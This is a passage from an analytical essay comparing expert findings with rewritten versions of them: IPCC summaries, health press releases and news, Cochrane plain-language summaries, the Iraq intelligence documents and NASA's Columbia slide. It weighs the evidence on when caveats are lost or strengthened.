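An experiment in the same survey could have helped settle this, because it randomly varied which government appeared to have made a comment. Authors saw six invented IPCC statements, each with a requested change, such as replacing "high confidence" with "medium-to-high confidence" in a sentence about crop failures and deaths from heat. Half the requests were attributed to the country where the author worked.

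The 167 authors in the main analysis accepted those requests about five percentage points less often than the others, a difference small enough to be chance. Detecting an effect of that size would have taken about 400 participants. Among the 19 authors who were not researchers, the gap was nearly 20 points and statistically significant, but 19 people are too few to support much of a conclusion.

Crippa and Bayer point out that real authors decide in teams and check comments against the full report, whereas participants in the experiment answered alone and without the report. An author may find it easier to favour a home government when colleagues share the decision and the report can be used to justify it. This explanation is plausible, but Crippa and Bayer acknowledge that they thought of it after seeing the results. So far, the evidence of favouritism is a correlation in one summary.

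### The case that approval distorts

Critics of government approval can point to examples going back to the IPCC's first assessment in 1990. Hughes recounts that when governments negotiated its overview, the American delegation wanted more emphasis on uncertainty, and the Soviet delegation wanted extra caveats and more about possible benefits to farming. Hai, in *The Global Politics of Scientific Consensus*, argues that governments' control over SPMs helps explain why an IPCC report did not emphasise the need to phase out fossil fuels. This wording mattered when the United Arab Emirates hosted the UN climate conference and a spokesperson said that the country was simply "quoting the science".

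Governments also disagreed about fossil fuels in March 2023, when they approved the SPM of AR6's synthesis report. EcoWatch's *How National Negotiators Influenced the Final Text* quotes the climate journalist Ajit Niranjan, who wrote that Finland tried to have the summary name fossil fuels as the root cause of climate change. Saudi Arabia objected, and the line was left out. The approved summary begins by saying that human activities have unequivocally caused global warming, "principally through emissions of greenhouse gases". The rest of that opening, as reproduced in Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–19 March 2023* (2023), mentions "unsustainable energy use" but not coal, oil or gas.

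A reader of the opening therefore learns in general terms which gases are to blame, but not which fuels produce most of them. It is less clear that the rewrite lost anything, because on Niranjan's account Saudi Arabia stopped Finland from adding a line and did not remove a finding that the authors had drafted. Finland's version was also imprecise, because deforestation and farming produce greenhouse gases too.

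Inside Climate News' *Corporate Interests ‘Watered Down’ the Latest IPCC Climate Report, Investigations Find* relays a more serious charge about the same session. According to the news reports it cites, delegates from countries that produce fossil fuels and meat obtained changes that directly contradict scientific evidence. That would break the rule that an SPM must agree with its chapters. Confirming the charge would require comparing the approved sentences with the chapter sections they cite.

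The cuts to AR5 remain the best evidence of distortion, because the drafts show exactly what was removed. Governments can block any sentence, and authors can refuse any revision that conflicts with the chapters. When they cannot agree on a wording, deleting the sentence removes what governments object to without contradicting the chapters.

### The case for clarity and ownership

Defenders see approval as a conversation that improves the text. The IPCC calls its endorsement process a dialogue between a report's users and its writers. Field told Inside Climate News that approval was "a little jewel" because it lets scientists test their explanations on the governments that will rely on them.

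Some comments support Field's view. A figure in the AR6 mitigation draft showed that solar panels and onshore wind turbines had about the same total capacity in 2020, but that wind had twice the share of the electricity market. The caption said only that the market share of these technologies was generally lower because of their "lower capacity factors", and the United States asked why wind's share was larger than solar's. The authors replaced this with an explanation that wind produces about twice as much electricity as solar from the same installed capacity. A non-specialist had noticed a gap that the experts had missed, and filling it did not change the finding.

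Approval may also make it harder for governments to dismiss a report later. De Pryck writes in *Governmental Approval* that approval turns governments into active participants and creates ownership of the content. That benefit is harder to measure than a word count. Ownership can also help a government that prefers weak wording, because an approved sentence carries the IPCC's authority even when it is vague.

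Researchers have also argued about whether approved summaries are easier to read. Barkemeyer and colleagues (2016) scored SPMs with Flesch Reading Ease, a formula based on word and sentence length. They concluded that SPMs were harder to read than tabloids, quality newspapers and scientific media, and that approval often made them harder still.

Mach and colleagues objected to both the data and the formula. The SPM texts contained strings of chapter references, which are not prose and distort the average length of words and sentences. With those removed, along with all text from figures and tables, the Flesch score improved in four of the eight summaries and fell in the others. The formula can also score a paragraph full of abbreviations such as "RF" and "ppm" as easy to read, because the abbreviations are short.

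Mach and colleagues therefore added five measures from Coh-Metrix, a program that analyses features such as sentence structure, concrete vocabulary and links between ideas. After approval, seven of the eight summaries repeated and connected their key terms more clearly, and five used more connecting words, but only three had simpler sentence structure. Adding "because" or "as a result" lengthens a sentence, which lowers its Flesch score even though it may help a newcomer follow the argument.

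Mach and colleagues also chose different texts for comparison. They argue that an SPM will never read like a tabloid, so they used professionally edited summaries from the World Bank and the US National Climate Assessment. The SPMs did about as well on several measures, but four had clearly lower Flesch scores and seven used more abstract, jargon-heavy wording.

The two teams disagree less than they seem to. Barkemeyer and colleagues were right that SPMs are hard for a newspaper reader to read, but the reanalysis undermines their claim that approval often makes them harder. Neither team tested whether anyone understood the summaries. A better readability score also wouldn't show that a summary is faithful to its source, since deleting a complicated caveat usually makes a text easier to read.

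### Whether the IPCC understates risk

A third group of critics thinks the IPCC is too cautious, whether or not governments interfere. Brysse and colleagues (2013) argued that climate scientists tend to err "on the side of least drama". Pielke's *Does the IPCC Exaggerate Climate Science?* recounts the argument that professional norms and the fear of being called alarmist lead scientists to understate risks. If so, the bias is already in the chapters, and even a faithful SPM would pass it on.

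ConservationBytes' *Even the IPCC undersells the climate emergency* (2019) extends the same complaint to the IPCC's calibrated language. In a related study, Herrando-Pérez and colleagues (2019) counted the calibrated terms in AR5's physical-science volume and found an average confidence rating of "medium", which they considered remarkably conservative. But this average does not show that IPCC authors were too cautious, because "medium confidence" was the right description if the evidence for a typical finding was middling.

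A comparison of matched claims points in the opposite direction. Galiani, Mettola La Giglia and Sosa (2026), in *Divergence in Climate Change Communication*, had language models score about 114,000 pairs of claims from all six assessments and from ten American and British news outlets. Each pair matched a claim in an SPM with one in its longer, more detailed Technical Summary, or a claim in a news story with one in the SPM. At both stages, the rewrite leaned towards the more severe end of its source but stayed within the ranges that the IPCC accepts.

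AR6 projects a sea level rise of 0.28 to 1.01 metres by 2100 across emissions scenarios. A summary that mentioned only a rise of "up to a metre" would stay within that range but leave out its lower end.

Most of the shift Galiani and colleagues measured came from selective emphasis. The loss of uncertainty terms contributed less, and the choice of worst-case emissions scenarios contributed almost nothing. Because the study compares matched claims, it comes closer than Janzwood's counts to testing whether summaries inflate the certainty of a given finding. The results suggest that they do, but that this inflation is a smaller problem than selective emphasis. The study cannot show what authors lost or changed between the chapters and the Technical Summary.

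The effect was also modest. According to Pielke, who has long criticised the IPCC's use of extreme scenarios, the shift from Technical Summary to SPM was between 4% and 13% of the maximum, depending on the assessment, or an average of roughly 0.1 to 0.3 points on a scale from −2 to +2. The shift was in the same direction for all three models, although one gave systematically lower scores. This agreement is reassuring only if the models don't share the same biases in how they interpret text.

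Pielke believes that these results comprehensively refute Brysse and colleagues, but the two studies measure different things. Galiani and colleagues compare a summary with another IPCC document, while Brysse and colleagues compare the IPCC's projections with what the evidence warrants. If a chapter's range for sea-level rise were too low, an SPM could emphasise the top of that range and still understate the danger. Detecting the error would require comparing the range with later observations or with evidence that the authors had missed. The matched claims do count against the narrower idea that SPMs routinely tone down the reports they summarise.

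That finding is compatible with the cuts to AR5. Governments may remove a figure that assigns responsibility for emissions but keep a severe projection, and a comparison of matched claims would miss the removed figure because it has no counterpart in the approved text. An average shift towards severity is therefore weak evidence of whether a summary omits politically inconvenient material.

### Who controls the text of the AI equivalent

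The International AI Safety Report, an assessment of advanced AI that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs, gives governments less power over its wording than the IPCC, where a delegation can block a sentence. Countries and international organisations nominate members of an advisory panel, which comments on the drafts. But the report states that the independent experts who write it have full discretion over its content.

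The writers can therefore keep a politically awkward figure that an IPCC plenary might remove. But they can also turn down a reasonable request for an explanation, and governments have not agreed to the wording line by line. Experts who control the text can still leave findings out. The IPCC authors who omitted low-confidence findings from their summaries did so before any delegate could object, partly for lack of space.

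## Medical summaries, press releases and news compared with their sources

Scientists and a university press officer usually draft the press release for a medical paper together. Journalists then write stories from the release, often with little time to check the paper. This process has no equivalent of the IPCC's approval session. The paper, press release and news stories are all public, so researchers can compare them to find where a claim changed.

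### From the paper to the news

Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2014), in *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press*, examined 462 press releases on health research that 20 leading British universities issued in 2011, along with the papers behind them and 668 news stories. They looked for three kinds of exaggeration relative to the paper: more direct or explicit advice, stronger causal claims, and results from animals, cells or simulations that were made to sound more like results about people. Changing "drinking wine is associated with increased cancer rates" to "drinking wine increases cancer risk", for example, would count as a stronger causal claim.

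| Kind of exaggeration | Share of releases | Share of news after an exaggerated release | Share of news after other releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | 40% | 58% | 17% |
| Causal claim | 33% | 81% | 18% |
| Inference to people | 36% | 86% | 10% |

Each row covers only the releases to which it could apply, so the causal row, for instance, covers 182 releases about correlational studies. The rates imply that roughly 70% to 85% of exaggerated news stories were based on releases that had already exaggerated.

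That is still a correlation, and a tempting subject might lead a press officer and a journalist to exaggerate independently. Sumner and colleagues think copying is the likelier explanation, because other research identifies press releases as the main source of science news.

Their baseline has a weakness too, because a release that repeats a paper's own overstatement counts as accurate. Overstatement can start as early as the abstract. *Spin in Published Reports of Tinnitus Randomized Controlled Trials* found that 11 of the 87 articles it covers had a stronger conclusion in the abstract than in the full text. A paper can also be too cautious, in which case a bolder release might be justified. Sumner and colleagues consider that less common, because researchers are under pressure to publish striking results.

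### A trial with altered press releases

*Claims of causality in health news* (Adams, Challenger and colleagues, 2019) tested the effects of changing press releases. Nine British press offices sent the researchers 312 releases before publication, and the researchers randomly assigned each to one of four groups. For the first group, they suggested headlines and main claims that matched the evidence, with words like "may" for observational studies and direct causal wording for experiments. For the second, they suggested a sentence about whether the study could show cause and effect. For the third, they suggested both changes, and for the control group, only an irrelevant synonym, such as "drink" for "beverage". Press offices were free to refuse the suggestions.

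Adams and colleagues then analysed 2,257 news items in two ways. One analysis kept the releases in their randomly assigned groups, whether or not the press offices had followed the suggestions. The other grouped the releases by what they finally contained.

| Share of news items with | Suggestion made | No suggestion | Release had the feature | Release lacked it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A headline that matched the evidence | 56% | 52% | 60% | 32% |
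| A main claim that matched the evidence | 62% | 60% | 67% | 39% |
| A statement about cause and effect | 15% | 10% | 20% | under 1% |

Among the randomised comparisons, only the four-point difference in headlines was statistically significant. The trial was unlikely to find more because the two groups' releases ended up similar. Press officers had already matched most claims to the evidence before they received any suggestions, and they rejected many of the suggestions they received. In the final releases, 91% of main claims matched the evidence with the intervention and 82% without it. *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news* (Bratton, Adams and colleagues, 2020) reports a similar shift towards caution after the 2014 study.

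The large differences in the right-hand columns therefore have the same weakness as the 2014 results. Careful releases may come from careful scientists or cover subjects that journalists treat with more care.

The last row shows that even when a release explained whether the study could show cause and effect, 80% of news items left the explanation out. When the release had no such explanation, almost no journalist supplied one. Journalists could recover a missing caveat from the paper, but readers evidently can't count on them to do so.

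### Cochrane's summaries for patients

Cochrane, an international non-profit organisation that reviews medical evidence, publishes a plain-language summary with each of its reviews. The people who wrote the review usually write the summary too, so no press officer or journalist is involved.

Cochrane's plain language summaries often leave out what Cochrane asks for. *Cochrane plain language summaries are highly heterogeneous with low adherence* (Jelicic Kadic, Fidahic and colleagues, 2016) checked 1,738 summaries against Cochrane's standards. None met all the measured standards, and the average summary of a review with at least one study met 57%. Of those summaries, 56% addressed the quality of the studies and 15% gave details of the people studied. Three quarters of all the summaries were shorter than the recommended minimum of 400 words, and one had 46. Summaries have improved since, but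 *ChatGPT‐4o Compared With Human Researchers in Writing Plain‐Language Summaries for Cochrane Reviews* (Ágústsdóttir, Rosenberg and Baker, 2025) still describes adherence as variable.

Cochrane's standards also require a summary's key messages to agree with the review. Jelicic Kadic and colleagues did not measure this agreement, because that requires comparing the summary with the review.

Šuto, Marušić and Buljan (2023), in *Linguistic analysis of plain language summaries and corresponding scientific summaries*, compared the plain-language summaries and scientific abstracts of 275 Cochrane reviews of cancer treatments. They sorted each text's conclusions into nine categories, such as "positive", "positive inconclusive" and "unclear". The two texts fell into different categories in only seven cases, or 2.5%, although the typical plain-language summary was about 40% shorter. Since the categories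 separate firm conclusions from tentative ones, authors evidently seldom turn "this might work" into "this works". But they compared the summaries with abstracts, not with the full reviews, and a summary can leave out a side effect or a patient group without changing category.

Such a comparison can miss a loss of meaning, as a review of measures against respiratory viruses shows. Its plain-language summary called it "uncertain whether wearing masks or N95/P2 respirators helps" to slow the spread, but many commentators took the review to show that masks don't work. Cochrane's editor-in-chief explained in *Statement on 'Physical interventions to interrupt or reduce the spread'* (2023) that the review had examined programmes that promote mask wearing. In the most heavily weighted community trial, only 42.3% of people encouraged to wear masks did so, compared with 13.3% of the others. Such a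 trial gives little evidence about the risk to a person who does wear one.

The summary had kept the uncertainty but made the scope unclear. Cochrane apologised for wording that was "open to misinterpretation" and asked the authors to clarify both the summary and the abstract, so comparing the two would not have revealed the problem. In June 2024 Cochrane dropped the request because it had decided that the changes would not affect the scientific integrity of the content.

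Most Cochrane plain language summaries give no firm answer. *Conclusiveness, linguistic characteristics and readability of Cochrane plain language summaries* (Banić, Fidahić and colleagues, 2022) found no conclusive message in 80% of 4,360 summaries. *Conclusiveness, readability and textual characteristics of plain language summaries* (Bralić, Mijatović and colleagues, 2024) used a language model to classify the conclusions of 8,474 summaries and rated only 8.4% as conclusive. Banić and colleagues point out that being inconclusive is not a fault in a summary if the review was inconclusive too. A sudden rise in conclusive summaries without better trials would be more worrying than the current low rate.

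Clearer writing does not guarantee better understanding either. Cochrane's *Plain Language Summary Pilot Project Final evaluation report* (2021) describes a year in which three professional writers summarized Cochrane reviews in place of the reviews' authors. In a mid-year test, consumers found the professionals' summaries clearer, but those who read the ordinary summaries gave more correct answers about the content. Cochrane also tried to compare the accuracy of the two kinds but found its method too open to interpretation. It dropped the test from the final evaluation because the project's sponsor was confident in the writers' work. Before publication, copy-editors and review groups made more than minor changes to 75 of 95 summaries, and some of these changes were apparently meant to correct inaccuracies.

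### Matched sentences from papers, news and tweets

Computer scientists have looked for the same problems on a larger scale. For *Modeling Information Change in Science Communication with Semantically Matched Paraphrases*, Wright, Pei and colleagues (2022) collected 6,000 pairs of findings from medicine, biology, psychology and computer science, each made up of a sentence from a paper and either a tweet or a sentence from a news story. In one of their examples, a paper associated dietary magnesium with a lower risk of death, among other outcomes, and a tweet said "#Magnesium saves lives".

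People with a degree in a relevant field rated 3,600 of the pairs from 1 to 5 for how similar their information was. The team scored the rest automatically because they were clear matches or mismatches. Even after the team removed the least reliable raters and replaced some outlying scores, agreement between raters was between 0.52 and 0.57, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Wright and colleagues then trained a model on the ratings and applied it to 1.1 million pairs from news stories and papers. Press releases and science magazines stayed closer to the papers than general news outlets did. In a separate analysis of tweets, organisations stayed closer than individuals, while verified accounts and those with many followers strayed further. But a low score doesn't prove distortion, because a journalist who adds a helpful explanation also changes the information.

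In *Understanding Fine-grained Distortions in Reports of Scientific Findings*, annotators labeled about 800 of the closely matched pairs for causality, certainty, generality and sensationalism to find out what kind of change had occurred.

| Change from paper to report | News | Tweets |
|---|---|---|
| More general | 42.5% | 67.4% |
| More specific | 28.5% | 16.5% |
| More certain | 33.0% | 32.9% |
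| Stronger causal claim | 14.2% | 12.4% |
| Clearly more sensational | 39.6% | 50.6% |

Certainty changed in 60% of all pairs, and more than a quarter of the reports sounded less certain than the paper. The rate of stronger causal claims is well below the 39% that Sumner and colleagues found in news, but they counted only stories about correlational studies, whereas the annotated pairs also include findings that were already causal and could not be made more so. These percentages don't describe science reporting as a whole, because the sample excluded near-copies and pairs with little in common.

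The annotators' agreement on causality, certainty and generality was only about 0.2, whereas Sumner's coders, who spent three to four hours on each paper and its coverage, reached 0.88 on a similar scale. Disagreement matters most for certainty and causality, because annotators labelled the two sentences in a pair separately. If each final label had an 80% chance of being right and mistakes fell evenly on the three other options, two sentences with the same certainty would receive different labels about 35% of the time. The study combined several people's labels, which reduces such errors but can't remove them, so the 60% figure is probably too high.

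The evidence on scope is stronger. Annotators compared the two sentences directly. Random mistakes would make the report look too specific about as often as too general, but among tweets, claims that were too general outnumbered those that were too specific by four to one.

### What the rewriter gains

Press releases tend to overstate findings, and tweets tend to generalise them. News stories mostly follow the press release when there is one, and they soften some findings while strengthening others. Cochrane summaries rarely change the conclusion but often omit who was studied and how good the studies were. This pattern may arise partly because each kind of writer is rewarded for different things.

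University press officers want coverage, and the scientists who approve their releases often do too. In theory, a rewriter with that interest does best by disclosing less, as the prosecutor does in Kamenica and Gentzkow's model. But exaggeration may not increase coverage. In the 2014 study, 57% of releases with exaggerated causal claims made the news, compared with 50% of the others. That difference could be due to chance, but the data are also compatible with an advantage of 22 percentage points, so they don't show that exaggeration is useless. The trial is more reassuring about caution. In it, 55% of releases made the news whether or not the researchers had suggested better-matched claims, and suggesting a statement about cause and effect made no significant difference either.

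If so, some press officers overstate findings to win coverage they would have got anyway. Sumner and colleagues blame competition between universities and the pressure on journalists to write more in less time. Journalists in a hurry have good reason to copy the release, and copying spreads both its caveats and its mistakes, though evidently not to the same extent.

On social media, the reward is attention. The accounts with the most followers also changed findings most, but they may just add more commentary. Cochrane authors have less to gain from a bold summary, and their conclusions must match a review published under their names. A missing detail about the patients is less likely to embarrass them than a false conclusion. This explanation fits the evidence, but nobody has tested it by varying the rewards, and the genres differ in many other ways, including length, subject and editing.

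### Which caveats can go

A lay reader does not need everything in a paper. In its standards, Cochrane tells authors to leave out details of their literature search, and 99% of the summaries in the 2016 audit complied. *Guidance for writing a Cochrane Plain language summary* (Pitcher, Mitchell and Hughes, 2021) allows only a brief mention of the methods but reserves a section for the main limitations of the evidence. Many caveats in the news are only a remark that more research is needed, which is true of nearly every study and changes few decisions. Replacing such a remark with the size of the benefit would probably help the reader.

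Even a short caveat can be important. Many medical reviewers use GRADE, a system for rating the certainty of evidence, which has standard wording for each level. According to *Efficacy and Safety of Cannabis Derivates and Their Synthetic Analogs*, reviewers write that a treatment "reduces" a risk if the certainty is high, "probably reduces" it if moderate, and "may reduce" it if low. An editor who shortens "may reduce" to "reduces" therefore raises the stated certainty by two levels, from low to high.

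Researchers have to test readers to find out whether a cut is harmful. *Do Cochrane summaries help student midwives understand the findings* shows how, with a trial in which 813 midwifery students read abstracts or plain-language summaries of two reviews, with or without the authors' conclusions. The students then chose the statement that best described the findings, and an expert panel decided which statement was right. For the review with uncertain findings, 42.7% of abstract readers chose correctly, compared with 39.3% of summary readers. The difference was not statistically significant, but the plain-language version could have been as much as ten percentage points worse.

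The same design could test the effect of cutting a single caveat. Researchers would randomly assign readers to a text with the caveat or the same text without it, then ask them what the study found and what they would do. If both groups chose the same actions, and the sample was large enough to detect a difference that mattered, the cut was harmless for those readers.

A trial could miss the harm of deleting a caveat for two reasons. First, readers may have overlooked the caveat even when it was there, as the low scores for the uncertain review suggest they might, so researchers would need to try a clearer wording before concluding that the caveat was useless. Second, the caveat may not apply to the participants. Deleting "nobody tested this drug in pregnancy" would change few answers in a sample of retired men, so the trial would have to include pregnant women.

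## Two decisions made on rewritten expert findings

Comparing documents can show that a caveat disappeared, but not how the omission affected anyone's decision. Official inquiries into the Iraq war and the loss of the space shuttle Columbia came closer to showing this, because investigators could read the experts' findings alongside the versions written for other people and question many of those involved.

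### The American estimate and the white paper

In October 2002, while Congress debated military action against Iraq, the US intelligence agencies completed a classified National Intelligence Estimate, their joint assessment of Iraq's chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Three days later the Director of Central Intelligence published a public white paper on the same subject. The forces that invaded in March 2003 found no significant stocks of chemical or biological weapons.

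The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004) prints the main judgements of the two documents side by side. These are some of the differences:

| Subject | Classified estimate | White paper |
|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | "We judge that Iraq has" some biological agents | "Iraq has" some, for use "potentially against the U.S. Homeland" |
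| Chemical stockpile | "Little specific information", but probably 100 to 500 metric tons | Probably "a few hundred metric tons" |
| Hidden work | "We judge that we are seeing only a portion" of it | "Baghdad hides large portions" of it |
| A new drone | Probably for biological attack; Air Force intelligence disagrees | Probably for biological attack, according to "most analysts" |
| Aluminium tubes | For enriching uranium, most agencies believe; the Energy Department disagrees | For enriching uranium, most specialists believe; "some" disagree |

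Without "we judge", an opinion about biological weapons reads as a fact. The official in charge of the white paper told the committee that he had asked his staff to avoid "we" purely for style, because nobody had settled whose name the paper would carry. But his staff could have used other hedges. A 1998 white paper on the same subject used "we" only once and still contained phrases such as "Iraq probably" and "the evidence strongly suggests".

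The white paper changed the finding about hidden work more subtly. The agencies had inferred that they were seeing only part of what Iraq was doing, which partly acknowledged the limits of their own knowledge. The white paper stated this as a fact about Iraq's behaviour. It also dropped a condition from the phrase about the US homeland. According to the classified estimate, Iraq would attempt attacks there if it feared an assault that threatened the regime's survival, or possibly for revenge.

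The missing agency names mattered because the dissenters were the specialists. The Energy Department had the government's nuclear experts, and Air Force intelligence had primary responsibility for analysing drones. Officials said they never mention disagreements between agencies in public documents, in case the country concerned learns which cover story might be believed. But the white paper disclosed that some specialists thought the tubes were for conventional weapons, so Iraq could have learned this anyway, and omitting the names mainly kept American readers from finding out who the doubters were.

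Some edits made the threat sound worse, but others softened it. The classified estimate called Iraq's purchases "compelling evidence" of a uranium programme, while the white paper called the attempts to buy tubes "of significant concern". The white paper also added "probably" to the list of chemical agents that Iraq was producing.

Even a faithful white paper would have misled its readers, because the estimate itself was wrong. *Iraq Intelligence Failures* (Kerr, 2004) recounts the committee's finding that the estimate's main judgements overstated the underlying intelligence or lacked support in it. Both versions included the unqualified claim that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, though two CIA analysts told the committee they would have preferred "we assess" or "we judge" in front of it. The "most agencies" that linked the tubes to uranium included two that collect intelligence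 but do not analyse it from all sources, while the four that do were evenly split.

Some of these faults came from an earlier rewrite. The estimate opened with key judgements condensed from its body text. A State Department analyst said that the agencies had failed to make them match "the back of the book", which worried him because many people read only the key judgements.

### The British assessments and the dossier

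Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee (JIC) assesses secret intelligence for ministers. On 24 September 2002 the government published a dossier on Iraq's weapons that drew on the JIC's assessments and carried its authority. The Committee of Privy Counsellors' *Review of Intelligence on Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2004), usually called the Butler Review, compares the dossier with those assessments.

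The most serious loss was the warnings about the sources. In March 2002 the JIC had called the intelligence "sporadic and patchy". In August it wrote that it knew little about Iraq's chemical and biological work since late 1998, and in September that much of its paper was "necessarily based on judgement and assessment". The dossier omitted these warnings but stated that the need to protect sources limited the detail, which may have led readers to imagine firmer evidence behind the text. The Prime Minister, Tony Blair, then told Parliament that the intelligence picture was "extensive, detailed and authoritative".

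The drafters tried hard to keep every statement within the JIC's judgements, and the Privy Counsellors concluded that the dossier went to the outer limits of the intelligence but not beyond them. A text could meet this standard, like the IPCC's consistency rule, and still leave out a warning.

The dossier also left out the purpose of one of its sources, the JIC's September assessment. The JIC had written it to help military planners, who have good reason to prepare for the worst. The public had no way to know that some of the dossier's claims began as precautionary judgements.

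The claim that Iraq could deploy chemical or biological weapons within 45 minutes combined faults from the original intelligence report, the classified assessment and the dossier. The report was vague, stating that munitions could be moved into place in 20 minutes on average and 45 at most. JIC staff thought this meant battlefield munitions travelling from forward stores to military units, but they left that out of the assessment. The assessment stated that munitions "could be" with units and ready to fire in 20 to 45 minutes. The dossier dropped this hedge, stating that the Iraqi military "are able to" deploy the weapons within 45 minutes. Some newspapers took the claim to cover ballistic missiles. After the war, Britain's Secret Intelligence Service (SIS) came to doubt a link in the chain that had supplied the original report, which no rewriter could have fixed.

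Keeping a hedge did not always convey the strength of the doubt either. The dossier repeated the JIC's caution that no definitive intelligence tied the aluminium tubes to a nuclear programme. But it left out that the tubes would have needed substantial re-engineering before they could enrich uranium, which was a strong reason for doubt.

### Whether better wording would have stopped the war

Members of Parliament and the American public could have asked how many sources supported each claim, how reliable those sources were and which experts disagreed. Governments could have answered many of these questions without naming an informant. Britain later adopted a version of this idea for its classified papers. The front page of each JIC assessment has since carried a box on the strengths and weaknesses of the intelligence, according to *Iraq WMD assessments, July to September 2002*, a chapter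 of a later British inquiry. The Committee of Privy Counsellors also considered having the JIC publish its own assessments with all their caveats. It accepted that the published assessments might be less persuasive, but called that "the price of using a JIC assessment".

One expert, Brian Jones, did object. He led the defence intelligence branch that analysed nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Five days before publication, he wrote to his managers that his team had seen no intelligence that "shows" Iraq had continued to make chemical agents, although they thought it probably had. His managers replied that another report justified the stronger wording, but secrecy rules kept him from seeing it. That report came from a new, untested source, and SIS withdrew it as unreliable in July 2003. The people best able to assess the rewrite had therefore not been able to see part of its source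 text.

A faithful dossier probably would not have changed the British government's mind, since ministers had already received the JIC's warnings. In the United States, members of Congress had access to the classified estimate, which the Carnegie Endowment (2004) described as the primary basis for their authorisation of the war. Most of the analysts the Senate Intelligence Committee asked about the rushed estimate thought more time would not have changed their fundamental judgements. Intelligence services in other countries broadly agreed with them, and even the UN's chief weapons inspector, Hans Blix, privately suspected that Iraq was hiding banned items. Readers of a faithful version would still have concluded that Iraq probably had banned weapons. More of them might have wanted to let the inspectors finish first, but neither inquiry could test that.

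Many critics think political intent mattered more than wording. In 2004 the Senate committee found no evidence that officials had pressured analysts to change their judgements about Iraq's weapons. The Carnegie Endowment disputed this at once, saying the committee had told "less than half the story". In a later report, described in Arms Control Today's *Senate Committee Completes Iraq Intel Probe*, the same committee found that the intelligence available at the time did not support several of the administration's claims. Senator John Rockefeller said in the Congressional Record that the administration had "repeatedly presented intelligence as fact". Restoring "we judge" to a white paper would not have stopped officials who were prepared to go beyond the classified text.

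In the British case, the Privy Counsellors found no deliberate distortion, but they thought that writing a document for the government to use in advocacy had strained the JIC's neutrality. Lord Hutton, a judge who led an earlier inquiry, thought that the Prime Minister's press staff may have "subconsciously influenced" the JIC's chairman with their suggestions about wording, according to the British Academy. Intent and wording are compatible explanations here, because a government that wants support has a reason to prefer text without caveats, even if it never asks anyone to write a falsehood.

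### The Columbia slide

A piece of insulating foam broke off Columbia's fuel tank 81.7 seconds after launch in January 2003, hit the left wing and breached its heat protection. When the shuttle re-entered the atmosphere on 1 February, hot air melted the structure inside the wing, and all seven astronauts died (Columbia Accident Investigation Board, *Report Volume I*, 2003).

While Columbia was still in orbit, engineers assessed the strike and presented their findings to NASA on slides. Drawing on an analysis by Edward Tufte, a specialist in presenting data, the Board's report discusses a slide by the contractor Boeing titled "Review of Test Data Indicates Conservatism for Tile Penetration". The title meant that a computer model called Crater had predicted more damage to the shuttle's heat-resistant tiles than foam caused in tests, so its predictions seemed cautious.

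The last lines of the slide undermined that reassurance. According to them, the flight condition was "significantly outside of test database", since the foam that hit Columbia had a volume of 1,920 cubic inches (about 31 litres) and the foam in the test 3 cubic inches (about 50 millilitres). The foam that hit Columbia was therefore 640 times the volume of the test piece, which was little bigger than a golf ball.

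Bizcommunity counts five levels of text on the slide, including the headline, with the reassuring statements in large print at the top. The word "significant" or "significantly" appears five times with different meanings, describing the model's overprediction, the damage that foam could do, and the gap between the test and the flight. A manager who read only "significantly outside" could not have told whether the foam was twice or 640 times as large as in the test.

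Unlike the Iraq documents, the slide contained the crucial caveat, but the engineers gave it too little emphasis. Their title also applied a result about small pieces of foam to a very large one. "The foam was 640 times larger than the test piece" would have been a better title and would have needed no new information. Even with that title, the slide would still have been too narrow, because it was about tiles, while the foam broke through a carbon panel on the wing's leading edge.

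Clearer wording would have told managers that the engineers lacked relevant test data, but it could not have fixed the analysis or revealed the hole in the wing. The engineers might still have been able to discover the hole. Spaceflight Now reproduces the Board's finding that the information available during the flight was adequate to determine the foam's effect on both the tiles and the carbon panels.

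Managers could have asked how large the test pieces were or requested pictures of the wing. Engineers had sought pictures, but managers refused their request before the team's final briefing. NASA's safety staff could have objected to the slide's conclusion, but the Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that they had largely stayed silent about foam strikes. An honest slide title, shown early enough, would have made the request for pictures much harder to refuse. Whether it would have saved the crew is far less certain, because NASA would have had to find the damage and arrange a repair or rescue in time.

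The Board put more weight on management than on slides. It listed schedule pressure, reliance on past success and barriers to communication among the accident's organisational causes. The team studying the foam had a "fuzzy" charter and little direct connection to the managers running the mission, which the Board called "the single most compelling reason" for the poor communication. According to Hart Energy, the Board described NASA's widespread use of slides in place of technical papers as "an illustration" of bad practice.

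In *PowerPoint Does Rocket Science and Better Techniques for Technical Reports*, Tufte also names failures of engineering analysis on the ground as a major risk factor in the loss of both Columbia and the earlier shuttle Challenger, although a critic in Design Observer (2003) complained that he "again wants to blame bad information design". The slide can explain why a manager overlooked the 640-fold gap, but not why nobody with authority in the organisation looked for one.

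### Cases chosen by their endings

Investigators examined these documents because the decisions ended badly. They would have been unlikely to investigate a slide that misled managers about a harmless foam strike, or a white paper that dropped its caveats but turned out to be right. Foam had hit shuttles many times before Columbia's last flight, and if the briefings on those strikes were just as misleading, few people had a reason to reread them after the shuttles returned safely. The two disasters can therefore show how a rewrite misleads people, but not how often rewrites mislead or how often they lead to harm.

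Hindsight also makes the important caveat easy to spot. An investigator who knows that Iraq had no stockpiles can search for the sentence that should have warned people, but a reader in 2002 had to pick it out from many other qualifications, most of which may not have mattered. When the British dossier first appeared, readers found it cautious and even dull, and it attracted more attention after the war than before.

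The Committee of Privy Counsellors read several hundred JIC assessments on Iraq and found that misreporting of the kind seen in the 45-minute claim was rare. But that finding covers only the step from raw intelligence to classified assessments. The JIC had never published a document before the dossier, so there was no earlier record of how accurately its findings were rewritten for the public. To estimate how often rewriting loses meaning, researchers would have to choose a sample of rewrites before anyone knew how the decisions based on them turned out.

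## Experiments on how readers understand hedged and simplified findings

Readers can misinterpret even a hedge that a rewriter has copied exactly. Psychologists can measure how often this happens with the IPCC's likelihood terms, because each term has an official range of probabilities. They show people a sentence from a report, ask them to estimate the intended probability, and check whether their answer falls within the official range.

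### What readers think "very likely" means

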